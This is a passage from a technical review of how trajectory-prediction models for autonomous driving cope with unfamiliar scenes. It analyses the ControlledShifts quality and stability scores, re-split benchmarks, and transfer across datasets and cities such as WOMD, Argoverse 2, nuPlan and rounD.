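The first term measures the effect of familiar but harder inputs appearing more often. The second measures the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and the third measures the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in training.

If a re-split leaves the two sets with almost no inputs in common, this method has little to compare. In *LongComp*, no combination of contexts occurs in both sets. Cai and colleagues also allow the two sets to be compared on a simpler variable than the full input. If that variable is the difficulty class and $S$ gives each class equal weight, the second term is exactly the difference between *LongComp*'s stratified averages. The third term of the original version doesn't isolate novelty either, since inputs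 missing from training may also be hard. Properly separating novelty from difficulty requires a second model trained on such inputs.

### Making the comparison fair

Even with $B$ available, $A - B$ measures novelty only if the two models are otherwise comparable. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) removed left turns, right turns or fast trajectories from Argoverse to test methods for detecting unfamiliar scenes. "Fast" meant a top speed above the median, so this removed half of the training trajectories. They report that training on the reduced data was unstable and ended with a high training error. Part of any extra error on the withheld manoeuvres would then come from poor training. A uniform model should therefore train on a random subset of the same size as the reduced data.

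Random variation in training can also hide a small effect. In *SafeShift*, the second model, A-VRNN, had a minADE of 1.80 m on the random split's validation set and 1.99 m on the risk-based split's, although the latter contained no high-risk scenes. According to *Smooth-Trajectron++*, one version of Trajectron++ seemed worse than its competitors in the highD experiments largely because of one very poor result on a random split. It takes several training runs to show that a 5% difference, like the one *LongComp* found for new combinations, is reliable.

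If the withheld attribute depends on the future, the re-split also changes the relation between past and future in the training data. In the earlier example of 100 cars with identical histories, a model trained without the ten that turned would learn that such cars never turn. It would then fail on those ten, even though it had seen identical histories in training, whereas a uniform model would have learned that one car in ten turns. $A - B$ is large here because the re-split removed one possible outcome from the training data. *SafeShift* has this weakness to some degree because its scores partly use the recorded futures. *LongComp* largely avoids it by assigning agents to contexts from their history alone.

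## Combining several shifts into one robustness score

Each re-split in the previous section tests one kind of unfamiliar scene and uses its own models and measures, so the results are hard to compare. *ControlledShifts*, published by Navarro and colleagues in August 2026, divides the same WOMD scenes in three ways, tests the same five models on each division and summarizes the results in two scores. The quality score compares a model with a very simple predictor, and the stability score compares it with a copy trained on a random split.

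### Three divisions of the same scenes

Each benchmark uses its own version of the characterization function $c$ and the splitting function $f$ from the previous section to divide the scenes into a seen part (training and validation) and an unseen part (test). In the random split, called Uniform, $f$ ignores the output of $c$. Adding a benchmark only requires a new pair of functions, and Navarro and colleagues suggest basing further benchmarks on geography and the mix of agent types.

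In BackgroundAgents, $c$ counts the agents that a driver could ignore, using labels from Roelofs and colleagues. These labels exist only for WOMD's validation recordings, which is probably why the benchmarks use just about 45,000 scenes. The scenes with the most background agents, up to roughly 500, go into the test set. The number of other agents has a similar distribution in all parts. At test time, the benchmark also masks the background agents, so the model receives much emptier scenes than those it trained on, although Navarro and colleagues describe the test as exposure to dense but irrelevant traffic.

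EgoSafeShift withholds the scenes that are riskiest for the recording car. It adapts the safety score from *SafeShift* by Stoler and colleagues by centring it on the recording car. Navarro and colleagues' toolkit for computing the score also gives extra weight to interactions with pedestrians and cyclists and divides the total by the number of scored agents.

Environments withholds certain road layouts. Navarro and colleagues convert each layout into a graph and describe it with NetLSD, a method that simulates heat spreading through the graph. The heat that remains where it started after time $t$ is

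$$h(t) = \sum_j e^{-\lambda_j t},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are connected. Two connected points have the eigenvalues 0 and 2, so $h(1) = 1.14$. Two separate points have the eigenvalues 0 and 0, so $h$ stays at 2. Heat spreads faster through a dense network of junctions than along a few long roads, so the curve $h(t)$ distinguishes the two.

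They sort these descriptions into ten clusters and withhold the clusters with the highest silhouette scores. For a scene at an average distance $a$ from the others in its cluster and $b$ from the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, it is 0.75. A high value means a cluster is compact and far from the rest. The withheld clusters contain simple roads, mostly long parallel corridors where cars drive straight on, while the training scenes contain large junctions and wide avenues. The benchmark therefore tests whether models trained on complicated roads can handle simple ones, but not how they would cope with an unfamiliar complicated junction, which matters more for safety.

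For most pairs of test sets, 8% or 9% of the scenes that appear in either set appear in both. Two independent random samples of 15% from one pool would overlap by $0.15^2/(0.30-0.15^2)$, or 8%, so unusual roads seem to have little to do with crowding or risk. The BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift test sets overlap by only 1%. This may be because the safety score is divided by the number of agents, so many harmless agents would lower a crowded scene's score.

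### How the errors changed

The five models are AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer, MTR, and a "naive" network with 0.6 million parameters that receives only the recording car's past motion. The table shows how much each model's minFDE and collision rate changed from the seen validation scenes to the unseen test scenes.

| Benchmark | Naive | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR | Mean |
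|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | +12% / −12% | +27% / +12% | +23% / −34% | +21% / −37% | +21% / −39% | +21% / −22% |
| EgoSafeShift | +3% / +8% | +21% / +45% | +8% / +21% | +11% / +27% | +11% / +28% | +11% / +26% |
| Environments | −5% / −7% | +37% / −2% | +17% / −9% | +8% / 0% | +8% / −8% | +13% / −5% |

The naive model is a useful control because its input includes neither the map nor other agents. Masking agents doesn't change that input, so the 12% rise in the model's minFDE on BackgroundAgents must come from how the car moves in those scenes. The error of the other four models rose by 23% on average, probably in part for the same reason.

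On Environments, the naive model's error fell by 5%, while the error of the other four models rose by 17% on average. The unseen drives were therefore no harder to predict from motion alone, which is fairly good evidence that the unfamiliar layouts caused the increase. Much of the average increase comes from AutoBot, and the error of Wayformer and MTR rose by only 8%.

EgoSafeShift had the smallest rise in minFDE and the largest in collision rate. Its average miss rate rose by only 2%, so the added error seems to come mainly from forecasts that would have missed anyway and now miss by more. Navarro and colleagues take the collisions as a sign of hidden danger in the unseen scenes. But as in *SafeShift*, the recorded trajectories probably also come closer to other agents in the risky scenes. The results table in *ControlledShifts* has no row for the recorded trajectories, so it is unclear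 how much of the 26% rise in collision rate is due to the models.

The collision rate on BackgroundAgents is even harder to interpret. Wayformer's rate fell from 6.7% to 4.2% although its forecasts became less accurate. Navarro and colleagues write that predictions there rarely collide with non-background agents. If the measure ignores the masked agents, the rate would fall even with unchanged forecasts, because there are fewer agents to hit.

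### Calculating the two scores

The scores use five measures: minADE, minFDE, brier-minFDE, miss rate and collision rate. Let $e_m$ be a model's error on measure $m$ and $r_m$ that of the reference. The score on one benchmark is

$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m} \sqrt{\frac{r_m^{\text{seen}}}{e_m^{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{r_m^{\text{unseen}}}{e_m^{\text{unseen}}}}\,.$$

For quality, the reference is the naive model trained on the same benchmark. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on the Uniform split. A score above 1 means the model's errors are mostly lower than the reference's. The square root makes the score a geometric mean, so ratios of 2 on seen scenes and 0.5 on unseen scenes give a score of 1, whereas their ordinary average would be 1.25.

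AutoBot's minFDE on BackgroundAgents was 2.63 m on seen scenes and 3.34 m on unseen ones, compared with about 2.52 m on both parts of the Uniform split. Its stability for this measure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.52}{2.63}\cdot\frac{2.52}{3.34}} \approx 0.85 .$$

The other values are 0.88 for brier-minFDE, 0.87 for minADE, 0.84 for miss rate and 0.67 for collision rate. The average of the five is 0.82, which matches the published 0.824.

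Quality is calculated the same way. On BackgroundAgents, the naive model's minFDE was 4.7 times Wayformer's on seen scenes and 4.3 times on unseen ones, for an average of 4.5. The values for brier-minFDE, minADE and miss rate are 4.0, 4.9 and 1.5. The value for collision rate is only 0.66, because Wayformer's predictions collided more often than the naive model's. The average of the five values is 3.10.

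The next table gives quality first and stability second. The last column is the plain average over the three benchmarks.

| Model | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.19 | 1.00 / 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 2.46 / 0.82 | 2.29 / 0.79 | 2.10 / 0.92 | 2.28 / 0.84 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.85 / 0.92 | 1.98 / 1.02 | 1.46 / 0.98 | 1.76 / 0.97 |
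| Wayformer | 3.10 / 0.92 | 3.26 / 1.03 | 2.02 / 0.89 | 2.80 / 0.95 |
| MTR | 2.51 / 0.99 | 2.36 / 0.97 | 1.84 / 1.01 | 2.24 / 0.99 |

Wayformer has the highest average quality and the naive model the highest average stability. AutoBot has the lowest collision rate on every benchmark but the worst stability. Navarro and colleagues note that the quality and stability rankings are nearly opposite, which they take as a sign that the scores capture complementary aspects of robustness. They conclude from the collision rates that the large models' gains are mostly geometric and improve safety little. The naive model's low collision rate is also weak evidence of safety, because its forecasts end about 11 m from the true position on two of the benchmarks, and a predicted path that leaves the road rarely collides with other road users.

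### One result behind the opposite rankings

Quality and stability rank the models in nearly opposite orders only because of one number, the naive model's stability of 1.19 on Environments. Its stability averages 0.95 on the other two benchmarks, behind MTR, Wayformer and SceneTransformer. The rank correlation between quality and stability (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) is −0.8 over all three benchmarks and +0.6 without Environments.

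That number may well be due to chance in training. The seen parts of all the splits come from largely the same scenes, so a model should have similar error on each. MTR's minFDE on them stayed between 3.19 m and 3.32 m. The naive model's minFDE was 11.4 m on BackgroundAgents, 11.0 m on EgoSafeShift and, judging from the published averages, about 10.5 m on Uniform, but only 8.0 m on Environments. Removing some simple roads from the seen part can hardly explain this drop, since those roads were slightly easier for this model than the rest.

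An unusually good reference also lowers every other model's quality. This is probably part of why Wayformer fell from above 3 on the other benchmarks to 2.02 on Environments, although its own errors were also higher there.

Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so we can't tell from their results how much a score would change with another random seed. In *TrajFlow* (2023), five training runs on nuScenes gave a minFDE of 4.05 ± 0.07 m (a spread of 2%) for Trajectron++ and 13.48 ± 0.82 m (6%) for the diffusion model MID. The average stability scores of MTR, SceneTransformer and Wayformer are within 5% of each other, so their order could easily change with another seed.

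AutoBot's low score is further from the rest, but AutoBot may also vary more. For *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues trained four models nine times each on Argoverse 2, changing the seed and the division into training and test data. AutoBot's results were consistently spread out, while Wayformer's were close together. Since both models were trained and tested on the same nine divisions, the difference must come from the models and how they train. For comparison, *WILDS* reports the spread over at least three runs for every result. On its tumour-detection dataset, accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals was 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

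### What stability leaves mixed together

Stability mixes novelty with difficulty because the reference model's test set is random. The earlier re-splitting studies also mixed the two. *WILDS*, which Navarro and colleagues cite as a precedent for scoring against a reference, warns that a random split does not control for the evaluation data.

Measuring the effect of novelty would not require training a new model. If the Uniform test set and each unseen part each contain 15% of the pool and their overlap is 8%, they share about 1,000 scenes. Scoring both models on those scenes would show whether the model that trained without such scenes does worse on them.

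Another problem is that the geometric mean lets good results on seen scenes compensate for poor results on unseen ones. Suppose a model's error is 2 m on both parts of the Uniform split. If its errors on another benchmark are 1 m on seen scenes and 4 m on unseen ones, its stability is $\sqrt{2/1 \times 2/4} = 1$, the same as if both errors were 2 m. Similarly, Wayformer's minFDE rose from 2.11 m to 2.36 m on EgoSafeShift, but its stability is above 1 because the seen part lacked the riskiest scenes and was therefore easier than the Uniform one.

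BackgroundAgents also combines a perturbation with a shift. A model could fail because the unseen scenes involve different driving or because its input lacks most of the traffic. Testing the trained models on the unseen scenes with all agents visible, and on the seen scenes with the background agents masked, would help separate these effects. If masking raised the error equally in both parts, the shift would account for the rest of the increase. The masking is also open to Rahimi and colleagues' objection that agents judged irrelevant one at a time may matter as a group.

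The collision rate can dominate a comparison of stability scores. Without it, AutoBot and Wayformer would have the same stability on BackgroundAgents, about 0.86. The published scores are 0.82 for AutoBot and 0.92 for Wayformer because AutoBot's collision rate rose from about 1.6% on Uniform to 2.6% on the unseen scenes, while Wayformer's fell to 4.2%. AutoBot scores lower even though it still had fewer collisions. On EgoSafeShift, however, AutoBot is less stable than Wayformer on every measure.

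### AutoBot's unexplained errors

AutoBot's average error (minADE) is close to its final error (minFDE). On the seen scenes of BackgroundAgents, the average error was 2.47 m and the final error 2.63 m. On those of EgoSafeShift, the average error was 2.91 m, larger than the final error of 2.76 m. Forecasts usually start close to the truth and drift away. If the error grows steadily from zero, the average is about half the final value, and for Wayformer and MTR it was about 37%. An average error above the final one means that AutoBot's forecasts were further off earlier and came closer to the truth at the end.

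When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on WOMD, its minADE was 0.73 m, or 44% of its minFDE of 1.65 m. In *STEP*, minADE was 62% to 79% of minFDE for AutoBot and 58% to 63% for Wayformer. Some of the pattern may therefore come from AutoBot itself, but average and final errors weren't nearly equal in either study. Navarro and colleagues don't comment on this.

AutoBot seems to have given all six modes the same probability, so its probabilities carried no information about which future was likely. Its brier-minFDE exceeds its minFDE by 0.694 or 0.695 m on the seen and unseen parts of all three benchmarks, which matches the penalty for a best mode with a probability of one sixth, $(1-1/6)^2 = 0.694$. For the other models, the difference varies from benchmark to benchmark.

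A coding error or faulty training could explain these two oddities. If AutoBot's minADE had been 44% of its minFDE, its average quality would have been about 2.6 instead of 2.28, not far below Wayformer's 2.80. The low collision rate also needs checking before anyone treats it as a strength of the design. Plotting the error at each time step and looking at a few dozen forecasts would probably reveal the cause.

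### Choosing a reference

Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a reference is difficult. A constant-velocity rule would be principled, but they argue that it predicts so poorly that differences between good models would mean less. A small trained network is a stronger reference but harder to interpret. They leave open how to find a reference that is both principled and interpretable. The results on Environments suggest that the constant-velocity rule has another advantage, because it needs no training and so gives the same errors every time.

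The reference also determines how much each measure counts. The naive model has large distance errors but rarely collides, so reducing distance errors raises the quality score far more than avoiding collisions does. Halving Wayformer's minFDE on BackgroundAgents would raise its quality by 0.90, while halving its collision rate would raise it by only 0.13. Error in the final position also counts twice, through minFDE and brier-minFDE.

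Taking the geometric mean over the five measures as well would solve the first problem. Halving any one error would then multiply the score by the same factor. Changing the reference would multiply every model's score on a benchmark by the same amount, so their order would not change. With this method, the published errors give Wayformer an average quality of 2.34 and AutoBot 2.11, so Wayformer still leads, but by less.

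### Whether to use a single number

Each model has 30 results, from five measures on the seen and unseen parts of three benchmarks. A fixed formula makes these results easier to compare and prevents researchers from reporting only the shift on which their model does best. Reporting quality and stability separately also helps, because a useless model could have high stability. A model that always predicted that the car would not move would be equally bad with any training set, and its stability would be close to 1 wherever the cars travelled similar distances.

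Any average still requires deciding how much success on one test can offset failure on another. Equal weights imply that a model can make up for more collisions in risky scenes by predicting better on simple roads. In *STEP*, no model was consistently best across the experiments. Wayformer was accurate and varied little between training runs but was very sensitive to adversarial attacks, while ADAPT was often less accurate but withstood attacks best. Averaging these results could give both models a middling score, although a developer worried about attacks should prefer ADAPT.

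Using each model's lowest stability score instead of the average would prevent a good result from offsetting a bad one. MTR would then rank first (0.97), followed by the naive model (0.95), SceneTransformer (0.92), Wayformer (0.89) and AutoBot (0.79). But the minimum is more sensitive to one unlucky training run, so it would require several runs per model. The errors on each benchmark are more useful than either summary for choosing a predictor. They are especially useful if researchers also publish the error for every scene, so that others can apply their own weights and compare models on the same scenes.

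## Testing on other datasets and other cities

The re-splits in the last two sections keep the sensors, the labelling and the map format constant. Testing a model on a second dataset changes all of these, and usually the place as well.

### What differs between datasets

Road layouts, traffic rules and driving habits vary from place to place. The amount of noise in the tracks also varies with the sensors and tracking software used. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, report that WOMD's tracks are less noisy than those of Argoverse 2.

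The maps differ too. Argoverse 2 includes boundaries for every lane and marks which lanes are inside a junction, while WOMD has no boundaries for junction lanes and doesn't mark them as such. According to Feng and colleagues, consecutive points on a lane are 0.2 to 2 m apart in Argoverse 2, about 0.5 m in WOMD and about 1 m in nuScenes.

The prediction task also varies between datasets. Argoverse 2 has one focal agent per scene, which is never the recording car and stays visible to the end. WOMD has up to eight, which can include the recording car and agents that disappear partway through. The history and horizon lengths also differ, and WOMD's history is only 1.1 seconds, counting the current time step.

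Many of these differences have little to do with location, since a company that expands to another city keeps its own sensors and map format. Researchers therefore convert the datasets to a common task before comparing them, a step called homogenization.

Yao and colleagues' protocol uses the same history and prediction lengths for Argoverse 2 and WOMD. WOMD's recordings last 9.1 seconds, so giving every model 5 seconds of history leaves 4.1 seconds to predict. In Argoverse 2, the protocol ignores the future beyond 4.1 seconds. It also removes lane boundaries and junction marks from the maps, leaving lane centres and crosswalks. Each scene has one focal agent, which in WOMD is the first agent on the list that is not the recording car and stays visible throughout. The resulting training sets contain about 472,000 scenes from WOMD and 200,000 from Argoverse 2.

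The protocol comes from an earlier study, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024). In that study, retraining two leading models on the reduced Argoverse 2 data barely changed their errors on Argoverse 2, so the models apparently had not needed the missing map details.

Homogenization can't remove differences in noise or scene selection, and it can create new ones. WOMD's makers chose scenes for what happens after the first 1.1 seconds, so if the forecast starts at 5 seconds, some of the difficult behaviour is already in the history. UniTraj, Feng and colleagues' framework for training models on several datasets, uses 2 seconds of history and 6 seconds of future, places map points every 0.5 m, and scores only vehicles. The two protocols therefore turn the same WOMD recordings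 into different tasks.

### Transfer between the main datasets

Feng and colleagues trained three models on each dataset and tested them on all three. The table gives brier-minFDE for MTR, followed by AutoBot.

| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 / 3.36 | 4.50 / 4.48 | 7.38 / 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 / 4.35 | 2.08 / 2.51 | 4.68 / 4.43 |
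| WOMD | 1,800,000 | 3.10 / 3.73 | 3.63 / 3.23 | 2.13 / 2.47 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 / 3.07 | 1.99 / 2.54 | 2.13 / 2.47 |

The fairest comparison is within a column, where the test scenes are the same. Training on a different dataset from the one used for testing always gave a higher error, but the size of the increase varied widely. On nuScenes, MTR's error was only 8% higher when it was trained on WOMD than when it was trained on nuScenes. On Argoverse 2, training on WOMD instead of Argoverse 2 raised MTR's error by 75% and its miss rate from 30% to 44%. In both cases, WOMD was the better of the two outside training sets, and the order was the same for Wayformer.

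WOMD has far more trajectories than the other datasets, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoBot and 30,000 samples from each. WOMD was still the best dataset to train on when testing on a different one, although its lead over Argoverse 2 on nuScenes shrank to about 5% (an error of 4.42 against 4.67). They attribute the remaining advantage to diversity, since WOMD has about twice the share of turns and fewer easy trajectories. Size clearly helps too. AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 fell from 4.04 with 30,000 WOMD training samples to 3.23 with all of WOMD.

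Training on all three datasets gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error on every test set. But that model had trained on scenes from every dataset it was tested on, so the bottom row is little evidence of how it would do somewhere new. Measuring that would require training on two of the datasets and testing on the third.

### Transfer between cities

Comparing cities within one dataset tests the effect of location more cleanly than comparing different datasets. Feng and colleagues took 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan and trained AutoBot on one city at a time. The table again gives brier-minFDE.

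| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained on Singapore performed worst on average, which Feng and colleagues expected because traffic there drives on the left. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Boston model's error in Pittsburgh was 71% above the Pittsburgh model's, although traffic drives on the right in both cities. In Singapore, the two American models' errors were only 62% and 67% above the local model's. Training on mirrored Singapore recordings would show how much the side of the road matters. The experiment should also use several training runs, because AutoBot's results vary a lot from run to run.

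Standard benchmarks usually don't test models in a city absent from the training data. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the usual nuScenes split has scenes from both Boston and Singapore in training and evaluation. Its own benchmark trains models on Singapore and tests them on Boston, and includes a model trained on the full dataset for comparison. It covers detection, segmentation and planning, but does not score prediction separately.

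### A larger dataset that seemed to transfer worse

Yao and colleagues expected models trained on WOMD to do well on Argoverse 2 because WOMD is larger, but they concluded the opposite, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. The table gives minFDE in metres, with six modes over 4.1 seconds. The errors of WOMD-trained models on Argoverse 2 are calculated from the error increases that Yao and colleagues report. EP-F and EP-Q are two versions of their model, described below.

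| Model | Parameters | Argoverse 2 test, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 test, trained on WOMD | WOMD test, trained on WOMD | WOMD test, trained on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.79 | 1.37 | 0.83 | 1.54 |
| EP-F | 345,000 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| EP-Q | 334,000 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.15 |

When EP-Q was trained on Argoverse 2, its average error for a single forecast was 1.161 m on that dataset and 1.139 m on WOMD, a change of −0.022 m. When it was trained on WOMD, the error was 0.821 m on WOMD and 1.464 m on Argoverse 2, a change of +0.643 m. The model appears to transfer from Argoverse 2 to WOMD without losing accuracy, but to transfer badly in the other direction.

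But as with the re-splits, each of these changes also depends on which test set is harder. Let $e_{T\to S}$ be the error of a model trained on dataset $T$ and tested on $S$, with $A$ for Argoverse 2 and $W$ for WOMD. Then

$$e_{W\to A}-e_{W\to W}=\underbrace{(e_{W\to A}-e_{A\to A})}_{0.303}+\underbrace{(e_{A\to A}-e_{W\to W})}_{0.340}=0.643,$$

$$e_{A\to W}-e_{A\to A}=\underbrace{(e_{A\to W}-e_{W\to W})}_{0.318}-\underbrace{(e_{A\to A}-e_{W\to W})}_{0.340}=-0.022.$$

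The first bracket in each line is how much EP-Q's error on a fixed test set rises when it is trained on the other dataset, and it is almost the same in both directions. The second bracket is how much higher EP-Q's error is on Argoverse 2 than on WOMD when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. This gap raises the change in one direction and lowers it in the other, which explains nearly all of the difference between the two changes.

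Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, tested a model on the original Argoverse and on INTERACTION, a dataset of merges, junctions and roundabouts. When trained on Argoverse, the model had a minFDE of 1.06 m on Argoverse and 0.91 m on INTERACTION, so it seemed to do better on the dataset it had not seen. When trained on INTERACTION, it had a minFDE of 0.64 m on INTERACTION and 1.34 m on Argoverse. Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer to Argoverse is harder and point to INTERACTION's lower diversity. On a fixed test set, however, training on the other dataset raised minFDE by similar amounts, 0.28 m on Argoverse and 0.27 m on INTERACTION.

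Comparing models on the same test set also brings Yao and colleagues' other results closer to Feng and colleagues'. In the table, training on the other dataset raised EP-Q's error by 30% on Argoverse 2 and 43% on WOMD. The increases were 54% and 67% for EP-F, and 73% and 85% for Forecast-MAE, so the WOMD-trained versions of these three models lost less accuracy. QCNet is the exception, with increases of 73% and 46%. To fit QCNet into memory when training on WOMD, Yao and colleagues limited it to the 50 agents and 80 map elements nearest the recording car, which may have made that version worse.

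The two sets of models were trained on different prediction horizons, which weakens this comparison. The 2024 study trained the Argoverse 2 models to predict 6 seconds but scored only the first 4.1, while the WOMD models were trained to predict 4.1 seconds. If the longer horizon made the Argoverse 2 models slightly worse at short forecasts, the figures above understate how much training on the other dataset hurts performance in tests on Argoverse 2 and overstate it in tests on WOMD.

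### Task difficulty and noise

The choice of measure can't fully explain why the two results differ, because using Yao and colleagues' measure does not reverse Feng and colleagues' result. MTR's error rose by 1.50 from WOMD to Argoverse 2 and by 2.60 in the other direction. The measure makes little difference to Feng and colleagues' result because MTR did about equally well on the two datasets when it was trained and tested on the same one (2.08 and 2.13). In Yao and colleagues' version, all four models had a lower single-forecast error on WOMD, by between 0.08 m and 0.34 m.

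Starting the forecasts late probably made WOMD easier. To check, Yao and colleagues divided how far each agent travelled in 4.1 seconds by how far it would have gone at constant speed. A car that holds its course and speed scores 1 along its direction of travel and 0 sideways. One that brakes and covers half the distance scores 0.5 and 0. The scores were more widely spread for forecasts that start at 1.1 seconds than for those that start at 5 seconds, so the later task has fewer unexpected movements. Feng and colleagues' version of WOMD, which uses a short history, has fewer easy trajectories than Argoverse 2. Whether WOMD is harder than Argoverse 2 therefore depends on when the forecast starts.

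Argoverse 2's noisier tracks could add to the gap, since they make both the history and the ground truth less reliable. If the test data were the only cause, though, the gap should be similar for every model, but it was 0.08 m for QCNet, 0.10 m for Forecast-MAE, 0.25 m for EP-F and 0.34 m for EP-Q. Much of EP-Q's gap therefore seems specific to that model, which did poorly on Argoverse 2 even when trained on it. A model that already has a high error on its own dataset tends to lose less accuracy on another, as the LSTM did on argoverse-shift.

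Yao and colleagues also suspect that models learn less from easy tasks and clean tracks, but they leave the question open. With fixed test sets, little difference remains for this to explain, although WOMD's training set is 2.4 times as large and training on it might have been expected to give a clearer advantage. To separate the effects of task difficulty and track noise, researchers could train on WOMD with a fixed 1.1-second history and vary only when the forecast starts, then separately add noise to WOMD's tracks.

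### Polynomials, training on every agent, and size

Most predictors receive an agent's history as a list of positions, which for 5 seconds at ten steps per second is 100 numbers. EP ("Everything Polynomial") replaces the list with a fifth-degree polynomial for each coordinate, described by six control points, or 12 numbers. It represents lanes as third-degree polynomials and forecasts as sixth-degree ones. These curves are too smooth to follow jitter between time steps, so the network can't learn the jitter of a particular dataset. The lane polynomials also make the spacing of map points irrelevant.

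EP-Q lost the least accuracy of the four models on both test sets, but its errors on the dataset it was not trained on were not always the lowest. Among the models trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q made the best single forecasts on WOMD, with an average error of 1.14 m against QCNet's 1.32 m. With six modes, QCNet was better, with a minFDE of 1.02 m against EP-Q's 1.15 m.

In the 2024 study, Yao and colleagues shrank Forecast-MAE and QCNet to 313,000 and 413,000 parameters, and EP still transferred better, so its small size does not explain its robustness. What the models are trained to predict seems to matter more. QCNet and EP-Q learn to predict six modes for every agent in the scene, each from that agent's own point of view, while Forecast-MAE and EP-F learn to predict six for the focal agent and only one for each other agent.

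When QCNet was trained on Argoverse 2 with focal agents alone, its single-forecast final error rose by 1.80 m on WOMD. Training on all agents reduced the rise to 1.07 m, plausibly because focal agents reflect each dataset's selection rules, while ordinary traffic is more similar across datasets. The simpler version of this method, used in Forecast-MAE and EP-F, made little difference. The method did not help QCNet when it was trained on WOMD, possibly because of the limit on agents and map elements.

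Extra training data may increase a model's error on some datasets. Adding mirrored scenes, in which left turns become right turns, reduced EP-F's single-forecast final error on Argoverse 2 from 2.56 m to 2.50 m but raised it on WOMD from 3.45 m to 3.53 m. Both changes are small enough to be chance. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) extends the approach to a diffusion model that generates futures for all agents together, and argues that in-distribution tests and distance errors may both be poor measures of how well a model generalises.

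### Roundabouts and fine-tuning

In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues tested three groups of models on the German roundabouts of rounD. The first was trained only on Argoverse 2, which has mostly American roads, the second only on rounD, and the third on Argoverse 2 and then fine-tuned (trained a little further) on rounD. Fine-tuning took a twentieth of the training passes. The table gives minFDE in metres.

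| Model | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then fine-tuned | rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 6.34 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| FJMP (predicts agents jointly) | 15.07 | 6.99 | 5.78 |
| AutoBot | 12.46 | 3.18 | 3.99 |
| Wayformer | 8.07 | 2.68 | 2.98 |

Without fine-tuning, errors were 1.8 to 3.1 times those of the models trained on rounD. Brief fine-tuning removed most of the difference, and three of the four models became slightly better than their rounD-only versions. The country, the kind of junction and the recording method (rounD's cameras are on drones) all change in this test, so it can't show which of them the models had to adapt to.

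The models trained only on Argoverse 2 could apparently still predict who would go first at the roundabout, but not where the cars would end up. In each scene, a driver about to enter the roundabout either goes ahead of a car already inside it or gives way. Schumann and colleagues measured how well the forecasts separate the two outcomes with the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models trained only on Argoverse 2 reached 0.966 to 0.984, compared with 0.974 to 0.990 for those trained on rounD. Wayformer's AUC was marginally higher without any rounD data, although Schumann and colleagues describe the Argoverse 2 models as substantially worse on every measure.

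Lu and colleagues changed only the kind of junction, training a model on INTERACTION's intersections and testing it on the dataset's roundabouts. They report a minFDE of 1.56 m on roundabouts, about 10% higher than the 1.41 m on intersections. A model trained on roundabouts had an error of only 1.08 m there, so training on intersections instead raised the error by 44%. The roundabout model did as well on intersections as the intersection model did.

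Fine-tuning on data from a new place can make a model worse in the old one, which matters if the car must still drive there. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 WOMD samples and then fine-tuned it on Argoverse 2. Its brier-minFDE improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but worsened by 0.52 on WOMD. In the reverse order, it improved by 2.06 on WOMD but worsened by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. Training on the old and new data together avoids most of this decline, as the mixture of three datasets did, but takes more computation.

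### Choosing data for a new place

It would save a lot of work to know in advance which existing data will help in a new place. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to predict this for 24 datasets. They trained a network to compress each agent's motion and surroundings into 32 numbers, and described each dataset by the mean and spread of those numbers. They then measured how badly a training set $T$ covers a test set $S$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution, it is

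$$D(S\,\|\,T)=\ln\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_S}+\frac{\sigma_S^2+(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2}{2\sigma_T^2}-\frac12 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose both datasets have the same mean, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 3. The divergence is 0.65 if the wide dataset is used for training and 2.90 if the narrow one is. The measure thus favours varied training data, as it should.

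The divergence was 358 with WOMD as training data and nuScenes as test data, and 36,602 with the roles reversed. This fits Feng and colleagues' results. On nuScenes, MTR trained on WOMD came close to MTR trained on nuScenes, but on WOMD, MTR trained on nuScenes had 3.5 times the error of MTR trained on WOMD. Westny and colleagues also trained a small version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23. Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81.

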